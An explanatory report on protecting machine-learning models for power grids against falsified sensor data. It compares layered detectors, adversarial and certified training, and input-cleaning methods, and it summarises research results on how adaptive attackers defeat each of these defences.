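| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 2.97% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 3.94% |

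When the checks miss some of the same attacks, the second check is very useful, but the fourth catches only another 0.05% of attacks and adds nearly a percentage point of false alarms. Adding more similar checks cannot bring the miss rate below 2%. Cutting the shared fraction of misses from a fifth to a tenth would help much more, because three checks would then miss about 1.1% of attacks.

Even a three per cent false alarm rate would produce many alarms, because state estimation usually runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day. One detector that checked every run would produce about three false alarms a day, and three detectors would produce eight or nine. Attacks are rare, so almost every alarm would be false. CISA and its partners therefore advise companies to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events.

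A utility could instead raise an alarm only when at least two of the three detectors flag an attack. False alarms would fall to about 0.03%, or one every twelve days. But an attacker would have to fool only two detectors, and the combination would miss 2.8% of attacks even if the misses were independent.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how far independently written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed that separate teams write the same program and that a computer take a majority vote among the results. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

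Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, one specification for a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students wrote 27 versions without working together, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program they had tested heavily.

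Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more versions to fail. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. Two inputs each caused eight versions to fail.

In a follow-up study published in 1990, Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant traced the faults. Some students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, so programs written by different people could still fail together.

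Voting would still have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37. That is more than 30 times the rate expected if the versions had failed independently, which is about one in a million.

These exact ratios come from one small program, but detectors for a power grid can fail together for similar reasons. Two neural networks trained on the same historical readings may both perform poorly on a rare grid layout, even if different companies built them. They may also rely on the same SCADA data during an attack. In the black-box attack by Ren and colleagues, false data designed to fool a substitute model often fooled the real detector too, which is some evidence that models share weaknesses. However, the substitute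 was trained on that detector's outputs, so two separately developed detectors might share fewer weaknesses.

A second detector is therefore more useful if it doesn't depend on the same things as the first. It could read other instruments, or check whether measurements are physically consistent instead of looking for unusual patterns. A third neural network trained on the same records would be easier to install but would probably add less protection.

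### Why average miss rates do not describe an attacker who searches

The 10% in these calculations is an average over some collection of test attacks, and Knight and Leveson also used random inputs. A deliberate attacker looks for an attack that works instead of picking one at random from the collection.

On the most optimistic figure, only one attack in a thousand passes all three checks. But an attacker with copies of the checks could generate 1,000 independent variations and test them in private. The chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 3,000 variations, it rises to 95%. The attacker could then send only a variation that passed, so the control centre would never see the failed attempts.

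A capable attacker would not rely on luck at all. If a is the false data, and each check gives it a suspicion score s and raises an alarm above a threshold τ, the attacker can search for the a that does the following:

maximise harm(a), subject to s₁(a) ≤ τ₁, s₂(a) ≤ τ₂ and s₃(a) ≤ τ₃

An ordinary miss rate does not measure how much harm this search would allow. A set of checks might catch 99.9% of the test attacks and still leave a small region where an attacker can do serious damage. The miss rate can also overstate the risk, since missing 10% of attacks might not matter if every missed attack is too small to affect the grid.

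Adding a check gives the attacker another condition to meet. If the check changes nothing else, it cannot increase the greatest possible harm, but it may barely reduce it. In the three-bus example, the original attack made bus 3 appear to draw 0.6 units too much. The version that also hid bus 2's odd behaviour did not trigger the second check and still caused an error of 0.5 units, a sixth less than the original.

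Layers can still help in a way that miss rates do not measure, because the attacker needs a good model of every check before they can search for a way past all of them. They may be able to steal the detector's software but cannot easily model an operator who might telephone a substation. Results for the separate layers cannot simply be multiplied, so a test of the combination has to let the attacker adapt to every layer at once.

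### The case against more layers

Every layer costs money to buy and maintain. CISA and its partners warn that AI in general may require extra hardware and software to process data, and more security equipment to protect the resulting system. The same applies to a learned detector used as a defence. Someone also has to retrain the detector when the grid changes, investigate its alarms and update its software. A small utility might get more protection from spending the same money on passwords and software updates, especially since publicly reported attacks have not needed to fool a learned model.

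The usual reply is that the cost of defences should match the possible harm. In a fictional assessment of maintenance software, CISA and its partners list premature replacement of equipment as the main risk of a wrong prediction. Several detectors would be excessive for that software but justified for software that could disconnect a city, because a blackout would cost far more than the detectors.

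**Extra checks also take time.** Three checks that each need two seconds would add six seconds if they ran one after another. That delay doesn't matter for a calculation that runs every five minutes, but a protective relay has to act within milliseconds. Running the checks in parallel would cut the delay to that of the slowest check, here two seconds, which is still far too long for a relay. The practical solution is to keep such checks, and usually the learned models themselves, out of the fastest functions.

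Complexity is harder to deal with. When three systems can each alter, block or flag a reading, engineers may struggle to work out which one caused a problem. One layer can also weaken another. If the preprocessing step replaces an unusual reading with an estimate, the anomaly detector may not flag the estimate, although it would have flagged the original. A utility can avoid this by also sending the raw readings to the detector, but only if it knows about the interaction.

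CISA and its partners expect AI to bring new kinds of failure into the wider system, and want companies to include these in their safety and incident plans. They also warn that closer links between automated actions can increase the risk of cascading failure. These are reasons to test the layers together, since separate tests would not reveal how the layers interact.

Adding a detector makes it harder for a false reading to get through, but the computer it runs on also gives an intruder another possible way into the network. If each of four added systems had an independent 2% chance a year of letting an intruder in, the yearly chance that at least one did so would be almost 8%. An internet connection for updates or a supplier's remote access would increase the risk.

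The recommended safeguard is to let data flow only out of the grid's network. A detector on a separate network can receive copies of the readings and warn an operator, but it cannot send a command to a breaker. An intruder who took over the detector could still suppress its warnings or flood the control room with false ones, but would find it harder to use the detector to reach the grid's equipment.

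**Several layers may also make people careless.** A manager who has read that the system misses only 0.1% of attacks may postpone repairs to one of the checks, and operators may stop questioning a recommendation that has already passed three of them. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI can overlook information it misses and lose the skill to operate without it. Training and an honest estimate of how often the layers fail together can reduce this risk. The IAEA's rule that a reactor's other levels of defence do not justify running it with one missing applies here too.

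The strongest objection to layers is that the money for two extra checks could be spent on improving the first. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks, and all three share a fifth of those misses, together they miss about 2%. A single check that missed 1% would do better and produce only one set of false alarms. If such a check existed and kept that rate against an attacker who knew how it worked, layers would be hard to justify on these numbers alone. Supporters of layers reply that no known defence can guarantee this, and that a utility with only one check has no protection left once an attacker gets around it.

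Some utilities can avoid choosing between one defence and several by not adopting machine learning. CISA and its partners advise companies to consider whether an established tool already meets their needs before they adopt a more complex AI system. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) condensed this advice into a rule to add AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. If a conventional forecast is accurate enough, keeping it avoids both the weaknesses of a learned model and the cost of the defensive layers around it.

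## How much does robust training help?

Robust training aims to make a learned model's output change less when someone manipulates its input. In grid experiments, it has helped considerably against attacks like those used in training, but it can fail completely against an attacker who designs false data for the newly trained model. Mathematical proofs can cover every input in a stated range, including untested ones, but the proven limits for large grids are still too loose for an operator to rely on.

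### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the average error on past data is small. Adversarial training adds an imaginary attacker who makes each example as difficult as the rules allow:

minimise over w the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, f is the model with weights w, and the loss L measures the error. The attacker chooses the change δ from an allowed set S. The developer looks for the weights that do best against those choices.

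One training step works as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of past examples, such as demand readings and the demand that followed.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and searches for the most harmful change to each example. A common search method, projected gradient descent, moves the readings slightly in the direction that increases the error, pulls them back if they leave the allowed set, and repeats.
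3. It calculates the error on the altered readings, still using the true answer.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error and moves on to the next batch.

Suppose a forecaster takes the latest demand reading and adds half the change since the previous one. If both readings are 1.0, it predicts 1.0. An attacker who can alter each reading by 0.05 would raise the latest to 1.05 and lower the previous one to 0.95, pushing the forecast to 1.10. A forecaster that just repeats the latest reading would predict 1.05. The table compares the two forecasters' largest errors when demand is steady and when it really rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and then to 1.15.

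| Forecaster | Steady | Steady, attacked | Rising | Rising, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading plus half the change | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Latest reading only | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Adversarial training would favour the second forecaster because it never does worse under attack. But that forecaster ignores a real trend, so it is less accurate on clean data, meaning data that nobody has manipulated. This is the basic trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

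### Which false readings to train on

The developer has to choose the allowed set before training. Image researchers usually limit the size of the change, but a size limit alone works poorly for meter readings. In the three-bus grid, the coordinated attack raised two readings by 0.3 and left no residual, so a limit of 0.1 per reading would exclude it. A limit of 0.3 would include both that attack and raising P12 alone by 0.3, which bad data detection already catches. Training on changes that another check would stop can reduce accuracy for little benefit.

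For false amounts a added to the readings z, a suitable set would therefore be

‖(z + a) − Hθ̂(z + a)‖ ≤ τ, with aᵢ = 0 for every meter i that the attacker cannot reach

where θ̂(z + a) is the state estimated from the false readings. The first condition keeps the residual below the alarm threshold. The second stops the model from preparing for attacks that would require access to well-protected meters.

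Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, apply the same idea to demand forecasts. They let the attacker make any change that a detector would miss, reasoning that real attackers worry more about detection than about an arbitrary size limit. The drawback for defence in depth is that the model learns to resist only attacks that get past the detector. If an intruder switches the detector off, the model may face attacks far larger than any it trained on.

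Forecasting models also use sequences of past readings, and an attacker may control only some of them. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits both the number of time steps an attacker can alter and the size of each change. Forecasts in their tests were most sensitive to changes in the latest readings. Inputs can also go missing, and *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) trains energy forecasting models against the most harmful combination of missing data.

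### The control agent of 2021

An early grid experiment produced one of the most encouraging results. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used the KAIST-agent, which had won a 2020 competition for control agents. The agent reconnects lines and adjusts generators on a simulated grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. Each step represents five minutes, and a test episode lasts up to 864 steps, or three days.

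The attacker in this experiment cut power lines instead of falsifying readings. It could attack once every 50 steps and target only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the control agent did badly. They then trained the control agent for 100 rounds without an attacker and another 100 with one. For comparison, they trained other copies of the control agent against attackers that cut lines at random or favoured heavily loaded lines.

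The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout.

| Attacker during training | Test with no attacker | Random attacker | Attacker favouring loaded lines | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

The agent trained against the learned attacker had no blackouts in the ten test episodes without an attacker. Against the learned attacker, it kept the grid running for about 28 hours on average, compared with less than four hours for the original agent. The grid still failed well before the three days were over.

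The agent trained against random attacks lasted only 24 steps against the learned attacker, no better than the agent with no adversarial training. The best result, 333 steps, may be too optimistic because Pan and colleagues kept the attacker fixed while the agent improved. They left repeated training of both sides to future work, so the result does not show how long the agent would last against an attacker that adapts.

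Keeping the agent's code secret would not have solved the problem. An attacker developed against the KAIST-agent also cut the survival of a different competition entry, the NANYANG-agent, from 451 steps to 98. The KAIST-agent performed much better than the NANYANG-agent in normal operation but lasted only 18 steps against the same attacker, so choosing between them on normal performance would have meant choosing the more fragile one.

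### Voltage stability and attack detection

Later studies show how much the result depends on the attacker. *QSTAformer* tests a model that predicts whether voltages will recover after a short circuit, based on the first moments after it. The model combines a standard neural network with a small quantum circuit simulated on an ordinary computer. The attacks changed voltage readings by up to 0.05 per unit, or 5% of the rated voltage, which the study treats as within normal measurement error.

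Without adversarial training, one type of attack cut the model's accuracy to about 20%, and two others eventually made it wrong almost every time. With adversarial training, accuracy averaged 95.4% under the three types of attack, compared with 99.9% on clean data.

Those figures come from favourable conditions. The developers mixed clean and attacked samples before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test contained the same kinds of attack as the training. They left defences against evolving threats to future work. The data were also largely artificial. They ran 2,040 simulations of a 39-bus grid, used a clustering program to label the 1,150 unclear cases, and generated about 8,000 more samples with another model. A version without the clustering and generated samples reached only 64% on clean data and 54% under attack, which means that much of the final score depended on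 how the data were prepared.

Robust training did much worse in a comparison by Chen and colleagues. They trained detectors of false grid data against the fast gradient sign method and the slower Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that works. On grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses, the detectors still classified between 90% and 99% of ordinary data and conventional false data correctly. But they caught none of the false data that the attacker had adjusted to fool a learned detector. Two other ways of hardening a fixed model also caught none of it, while methods that varied the detectors caught at least 72%.

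The difference most likely comes from how the attacker prepares. Zografopoulos and colleagues explain that adversarial training leaves a fixed boundary between what the detector classifies as normal and what it classifies as an attack. An attacker can study the trained detector and search for new attacks that it classifies as normal. Because grid monitoring runs continuously, an intruder has plenty of time to do this. A detector could therefore score 95% against familiar attacks and near zero against an adaptive attacker, although the two studies tested different tasks and models.

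### Demand forecasting

For a forecaster, robustness means limiting how large an error an attacker can cause, because there is no simple decision boundary to cross. Anand and Pappas trained a model to predict one large customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. They then fine-tuned it on readings altered by an attacker who knew both the model and the detector. The detector's threshold allowed four or five false alarms a month.

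After this training, the average error was 46 kilowatts on clean data and 225 under attack, almost five times as much, even though the attacker stayed below the alarm threshold. Anand and Pappas do not give the original forecaster's error under the same attack, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the training helped. Their results on other data do allow a comparison. For road traffic, training reduced the error under attack by about 5% and raised the clean error by about 6%. For river flow, it reduced the error under attack by 16%.

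These gains are small, and the attack used in training may not have been the worst one. Anand and Pappas also tried an attack that needs only the recent readings, the alarm threshold and the true values the forecast should match, with no access to the model. Against the original traffic forecaster, it caused almost four times as much error as the gradient search. If the search in step 2 of training misses such attacks, the model isn't trained to resist them.

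### What a proof can guarantee

Certified robustness replaces a search for bad inputs with a proof of how much the output can change under any perturbation within a given bound. The proof shows that a model classifying grid conditions as safe or unsafe will give the same answer, while for a model that predicts numbers it usually gives a range that the output cannot leave.

The proof is easy for the simple forecaster described earlier. It multiplies the latest reading by 1.5 and the previous one by −0.5, so changes of up to 0.05 in each reading can move the forecast by at most 0.05 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.10. A neural network repeats such calculations over several layers, often setting negative results to zero between them. A verifier can calculate lower and upper limits for each layer's results from the limits for the layer before, which is called bound propagation.

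If a verifier tracks only the lower and upper limits of each value, those limits quickly become too wide. Suppose a reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two parts of a network each copy it, and the output is the difference between the copies. The true output is always zero, but the verifier would allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Better methods use straight lines to track how each part depends on the input. If the proof is still inconclusive, the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases. A complete method eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample, but it may take too long for a large network.

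*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) first applied these proofs to grid models, identifying regions of inputs where a security classifier provably gives the same answer. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to learned substitutes for optimal power flow on grids of up to 300 buses. The guaranteed worst violation could be about ten times larger than the worst found by conventional testing, which is the main argument for using proofs. The worst predictions occurred at the edges of the training input range, so training on a wider range than the model would meet in use reduced these errors.

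*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) builds bound propagation into training. At each training step, the program calculates an upper limit on how far the model could break the grid's rules for any demand between 60% and 100% of the nominal level, and adds this limit to the loss. The table shows the voltage results for models that predict the voltage at every bus, in per unit, where 1 is the rated voltage.

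| Grid | Proven limit on violation, ordinary training | Proven limit, training with bounds | Largest violation in 5,000 test cases, training with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 buses | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

A violation of 53 times the rated voltage is unrealistic, and the figure is that high because the calculation is loose for a large network whose training did not prepare it for verification. The reduction to 0.35 is substantial, but it would still allow a voltage to pass its permitted limit by 35% of the rated value. Giraud and colleagues accept that the figure may need to fall further before wide use. The true worst case probably lies between the test result and the proven bound. On the 57-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues proved that the model could never overload a line within the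 tested range of demand.

**A certified model can still choose the wrong generator settings if its demand data is false.** The certificate covers the model's own mistakes on any demand within the certified range. If an attacker makes bus 3 appear to draw 1.3 units when it really draws 0.7, the model may choose settings that are safe for 1.3 but could be wrong for the actual grid. A utility would therefore still need to check the demand data.

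Proofs also cover only some grid tasks. *Closing the Loop* (2022) found that one model of how a grid's oscillations die down was too complex for a guarantee over all its inputs. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many noisy copies of the input, takes less computation and can provide guarantees for certain kinds of perturbation. But Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Detect, Repair and Audit* that these perturbations may not match attacks that unfold over time in energy data.

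### Why clean accuracy sometimes improves

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) describes several earlier studies of load and wind power forecasting in which adversarial training improved robustness but, as expected, reduced accuracy. Training with bounds had mixed effects in experiments by Giraud and colleagues. On the 793-bus grid, the cost of the model's solution moved closer to the optimum, from 97.4% to 98.8%, but its score for matching active power demand at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

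In other cases, clean performance improved. The KAIST-agent survived longer when no attacker was present, and the electricity forecaster's clean error fell from 48.2 to 46.4 kilowatts. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), a study of equipment at the CERN particle physics laboratory, reports gains of 0.4% in clean accuracy and 4.7% to 18.6% under attack.

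The usual explanation is that altered examples act as extra training data and stop a model from memorising details of a small data set (overfitting). The CERN study had little training data, and Anand and Pappas also attribute their improvement to less overfitting. However, all three versions of their fine-tuned forecaster improved by almost the same amount, although each was trained against a different kind of attack. Some of the gain might have come from the additional training alone. Fine-tuning another version for equally long on clean data would have shown whether it did.

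Training against deliberate line cuts also prepared the KAIST-agent for normal operation, because its simulated grid loses lines to maintenance and hazards even without an attacker. Extra training time is a less likely explanation for the improvement, since the agents trained against the other two attackers improved much less. A detector or forecaster trained on falsified meter readings may not gain in the same way, because those readings resemble everyday conditions less closely than line cuts do.

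### Retraining when the grid changes

A model can also lose its protection when the grid's layout changes. If line 1–3 in the three-bus grid goes out of service, the readings for the other two lines can no longer be checked against a third flow. An attacker can then alter either one without leaving a residual. If a model was trained only on false data for the complete triangle, its training would not have included these attacks.

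The same problem affects certificates. A proof about a model trained to replace optimal power flow calculations depends on the connections and electrical properties of a particular grid, so it may not hold after a line trips. The largest model by Giraud and colleagues took 28 hours to train with bounds and 20 hours without. A utility could not repeat that after every switching operation. It could train a model on many likely layouts in advance, which would take more computation, or use conventional software until a suitable model was ready.

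### Large pretrained forecasters

Some newer forecasters are large models that a supplier trains on data from many fields and a utility can use without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked six of them. On electricity data, a white-box attack raised the error of Google's TimesFM by 27 times its original value, while the error of three others rose by 18% to 31%. These figures are averages over many attack strengths, the largest of which allowed changes to all 128 past readings. The attacker did not have to avoid a detector.

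Larger models were usually more vulnerable to white-box attacks. Giving a model a longer history made its forecasts on unaltered data more accurate but also gave the attacker more readings to alter. One model, TimeMoE, seemed to resist the white-box attack, but a black-box attack raised its error on electricity data by 37%, almost twice as much as the white-box attack did. TimeMoE's structure probably obstructs the white-box attack's gradient search without removing the weakness. The study did not test adversarial training.

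That training would take much more computing than ordinary training. Each step of the attacker's search takes roughly as much computing as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search makes training take about eleven times as long. *TimeGuard* (2026) tests a different defence, against poisoned data, on a forecaster built from a language model with seven billion parameters. Training with that defence took about 70,000 seconds, 1.43 times as long as without it. Ordinary training would therefore take nearly 14 hours, and adversarial training with ten search steps would take more than six days on the same equipment.

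Shi and colleagues add that adversarial training can fit such models too closely to known attacks. They also assume that the defender cannot change the forecaster's weights, as when a utility uses a supplier's model over the internet. The utility can still check or repair the readings before sending them.

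## Can manipulated inputs be cleaned before the model sees them?

In one test on real grid data, cleaning the inputs restored most of a classifier's performance under attack. But the attacker in that test prepared the false data without accounting for the cleaning, and an attacker who does account for it can evade it in several ways. Cleaning can also erase real events, such as a short surge in demand, when they look the same as false readings.

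### How the main methods work

Feature squeezing removes detail that an attack might depend on. One version lowers numerical precision, for example by rounding every reading to the nearest 0.1, so that a false change of 0.02 usually disappears. Another replaces each reading with the average of its neighbours. Rounding targets small changes to many readings, while averaging targets large changes to a few (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models*). A utility can also run its model on both the original and the squeezed data. If the two outputs differ a lot, the input may be an attack (*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, 2025).

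An attacker may choose a hundred small changes to the input that together are just enough to make a detector give the wrong answer. Adding random noise of a similar size can disrupt their combined effect. Randomised smoothing adds this noise when the model makes a prediction. Gaussian augmentation adds noise to the training data instead, so that the model learns to give the same answer for slightly different readings.

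Random padding randomly changes which of the model's inputs receive the readings. Suppose a detector has five inputs but the grid supplies only three readings. The control centre can put two zeros after the readings, two before them, or one on each side. It trains the detector on all three arrangements and picks one at random whenever new readings arrive. False data tuned for one arrangement may fail in another because each reading enters the network through a different input.

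A denoising network tries to rebuild the data as it would have looked without the attack. The version that Cheng and colleagues use, a diffusion model, works as follows:

1. The program mixes the readings x with random noise ε to get √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, where ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller ᾱ means more noise.
2. A neural network, trained earlier on data with known amounts of added noise, estimates the noise in the mixture.
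3. The program removes part of the estimated noise and repeats the estimate a few times.
4. The rebuilt readings go to the classifier or forecaster.

The network is meant to remove the false changes along with the noise, since neither resembles its training data. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), a study of images, explains that too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the content.

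### A filter that erases a real surge

A simple filter shows how cleaning can go wrong. Suppose a substation normally draws 100 megawatts, and the filter replaces each reading with the median of the latest five (the middle value when sorted by size). All readings before the start of the table were 100 megawatts.

| Event | Readings | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False spike | 100, 100, 130, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
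| Real surge, two readings long | 100, 100, 130, 130, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Real lasting rise | 100, 100, 130, 130, 130, 130 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 130, 130 |

The filter removes the false spike completely, but it also removes the real surge and shows the lasting rise two readings late. If readings arrive every four seconds, the delay is eight seconds. That would hardly affect an hourly demand forecast, but software that adjusts generators to hold the grid's frequency steady might respond too late.

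A shorter filter would preserve more real events but also let more false ones through. An attacker who knows about this filter can hold the false value of 130 for three readings, and the filter will then pass it on as a real rise. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in computer networks, also warns that smoothing and feature squeezing can damage clean data.

This problem is harder to see with denoising networks, because a rebuilt sample can look realistic and still show the wrong event. *NADD* (2026), which studies images, points out that the theory behind diffusion cleaning does not guarantee that the cleaned image belongs to the same class as the original. A network trained on few examples of a certain kind of disturbance might turn it into something more familiar, and an operator would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

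### Cleaning real sensor data

Cheng and colleagues compared several methods on readings from 41 phasor measurement units in the western United States. These sensors take synchronised measurements of voltage and current, here 30 times a second. A neural network sorted 2,468 twelve-second windows of the data into normal operation, voltage events, frequency events and oscillations. The table shows the network's F1 score, which falls when the network misses events or misclassifies them.

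| Cleaning method | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 51.3% | 38.1% | 51.2% | 8.5% |
| Feature squeezing | 95.1% | 60.5% | 57.4% | 89.1% | 41.7% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.4% | 64.9% | 60.4% | 94.1% | 42.4% |
| Singular value decomposition | 95.0% | 82.6% | 83.8% | 92.9% | 80.1% |
| Diffusion model | 96.1% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 91.4% |

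The low-pass filter removes rapid variation, and singular value decomposition keeps only the strongest patterns in the data. DeepFool, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for a very small change that alters the classification. Simple methods worked well against DeepFool but poorly against three of the other attacks, while the diffusion model kept the score above 91% throughout. The diffusion model lowered the score on unaltered data by only 0.6 percentage points, so it did not often erase events of these four common types, but it could erase rare events more often.

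However, Cheng and colleagues calculated each attack with knowledge of the classifier but without accounting for the cleaning step. Their results therefore do not show how the diffusion model would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that cleaning brings the altered readings closer to the originals. In the first step, mixing the same noise into both multiplies the difference between them by √ᾱ, which is less than 1. But with their settings √ᾱ is about 0.997, so this step shrinks the attack by only about 0.3%. Nearly all the reduction has to come from the denoising network, which is consistent with their measurements. The mixing would also shrink the difference between a normal window and one with a real event by the same factor, so this part of the proof doesn't show whether the method can tell attacks from events.

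Speed is less of an obstacle. The diffusion model took 18 milliseconds to process each set of readings from 40 sensors and 34 milliseconds for 160. New readings arrive every 33 milliseconds, so a network with more sensors would need faster hardware or less frequent checks.

### Random padding on simulated grids

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, tested random padding against a harder attack. They simulated 30,000 sets of 186 readings from a 118-bus grid and falsified half of them. Without an adversarial perturbation, their detector caught 98.6% of the false data. A white-box attacker who controlled 75 to 90 meters and kept the false data consistent enough to pass bad data detection cut the detection rate to between 1% and 19%.

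Li and colleagues then added zeros at random. With n zeros, there are n + 1 places where the block of readings can start. If an attack works in only one of them, the detector should catch a share of attacks equal to

1 − 1/(n + 1)

That would be half of all attacks with one zero and 90% with nine. In the experiment, detection improved sharply with the first one or two zeros and more slowly after that, but it did not follow the formula because false data made for one arrangement sometimes also worked in others. Li and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures. On data with no adversarial perturbation, padding reduced the detector's accuracy from 98.9% to about 96%.

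Adversarial training did less well in the same study. It caught between 6% and 69% of the attacks and took about 650 seconds to train, compared with 10 for ordinary training. With padding, though, the attacks that still got past the detector contained larger amounts of false data than before in some tests.

The attacker in this study could know the whole padding scheme but not which random arrangement would come next, and prepared the false data for only one arrangement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade the defence by preparing the data for several arrangements at once. They expect this to take more work and weaken the attack, but they did not test it.

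*Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to grids with 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. The researchers trained on several random arrangements of each sample to maintain accuracy with more zeros, which matters on small grids with few readings. Their data set had 40,000 samples, half of them falsified, and the attacker controlled from 3 of 20 meters on the smallest grid to 40 of 411 on the largest. The three attacks used random noise, one fixed noise pattern for many samples, and Gaussian noise refined in repeated steps.

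None of these attacks was designed to defeat the padding. Riya and colleagues report that the defence barely reduces accuracy in normal use, but they give training curves for the padded detectors instead of detection rates under attack. The study therefore shows that padding is practical on grids of different sizes, but adds little to the 2021 evidence that padding stops attacks.

### The 2025 comparison of three countermeasures

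*Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems* (2025), by Nicolas, Orozco and colleagues, sets out to examine adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and feature squeezing in industrial control systems. Its main data set, from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, covers 37 scenarios, including short circuits, maintenance and cyberattacks, on a small test system with two generators and two transmission lines. The second data set concerns the stability of a simulated grid. The table shows average accuracy.

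| Task | No attack | DeepFool | Saliency map attack | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or normal operation | 77% | 69% | 47% | 55% |
| Attack, natural event or no event | 78–79% | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| Exact scenario | 61–64% | 5% | 16% | 9% |
| Grid stability (second data set) | 77–78% | 35% | 36% | 65% |

The saliency map attack changes the inputs that most affect the model's output. All three attacks seriously reduced the model's accuracy, especially when it had to name the exact scenario. Nicolas and colleagues give no accuracy for a model protected by any of the three countermeasures, so their results don't show which works best. Some of the drop may also come from poisoned training, because the networks trained on data that included altered samples.

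### How an attacker can allow for the cleaning

An attacker can often average out randomness. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether raising one reading makes a detector less suspicious. A single trial with random noise may give the wrong answer, but averaging 100 trials reduces the random error to a tenth of its size. With padding, the attacker may not even need to sample. Nine zeros allow only ten arrangements, so an attacker with a copy of the detector can look for the false data a that minimises

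[ s₁(z + a) + s₂(z + a) + … + s₁₀(z + a) ] / 10

where z is the list of true readings and each s is the detector's suspicion score for one arrangement. This takes about ten times as much computing as attacking one arrangement. If the search finds false data that works in all ten, the random choice no longer protects the grid.

Randomness still helps against false data that works only some of the time, especially if the attack has to last through many checks. False data that passes under half of all random arrangements has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten checks in a row.

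Rounding readings can hide a model's weakness from an attacker without removing it. Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. A tiny change usually leaves a rounded reading the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But rounding can also enlarge a false change. Adding 0.02 to a reading of 1.04 makes it round to 1.1 instead of 1.0, so a false change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.1.

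An attacker can find such points by trying different values, or by ignoring the rounding when calculating which direction to change the input and applying it when checking the result. A related technique for testing image defences, backward pass differentiable approximation, relies on cleaned data staying close to the original, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Image researchers used such techniques in the late 2010s to break defences that had looked strong. For power grids, Zografopoulos and colleagues warn about fixed defences, including adversarial training and methods that transform the input or hide the gradient.

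Recent tests on sensor data show that attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the inputs are processed. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* examines a classifier for radiation readings at CERN. Its software rescales each window of readings and adds zeros to reach a fixed length, which are routine steps not meant as a defence. An attack that wasted effort on changing the zeros succeeded in about 8% of 296 test cases once its false data passed through the real software. An attack that took the zeros into account succeeded in 16%, so testing only the first attack would have understated the success rate by half.

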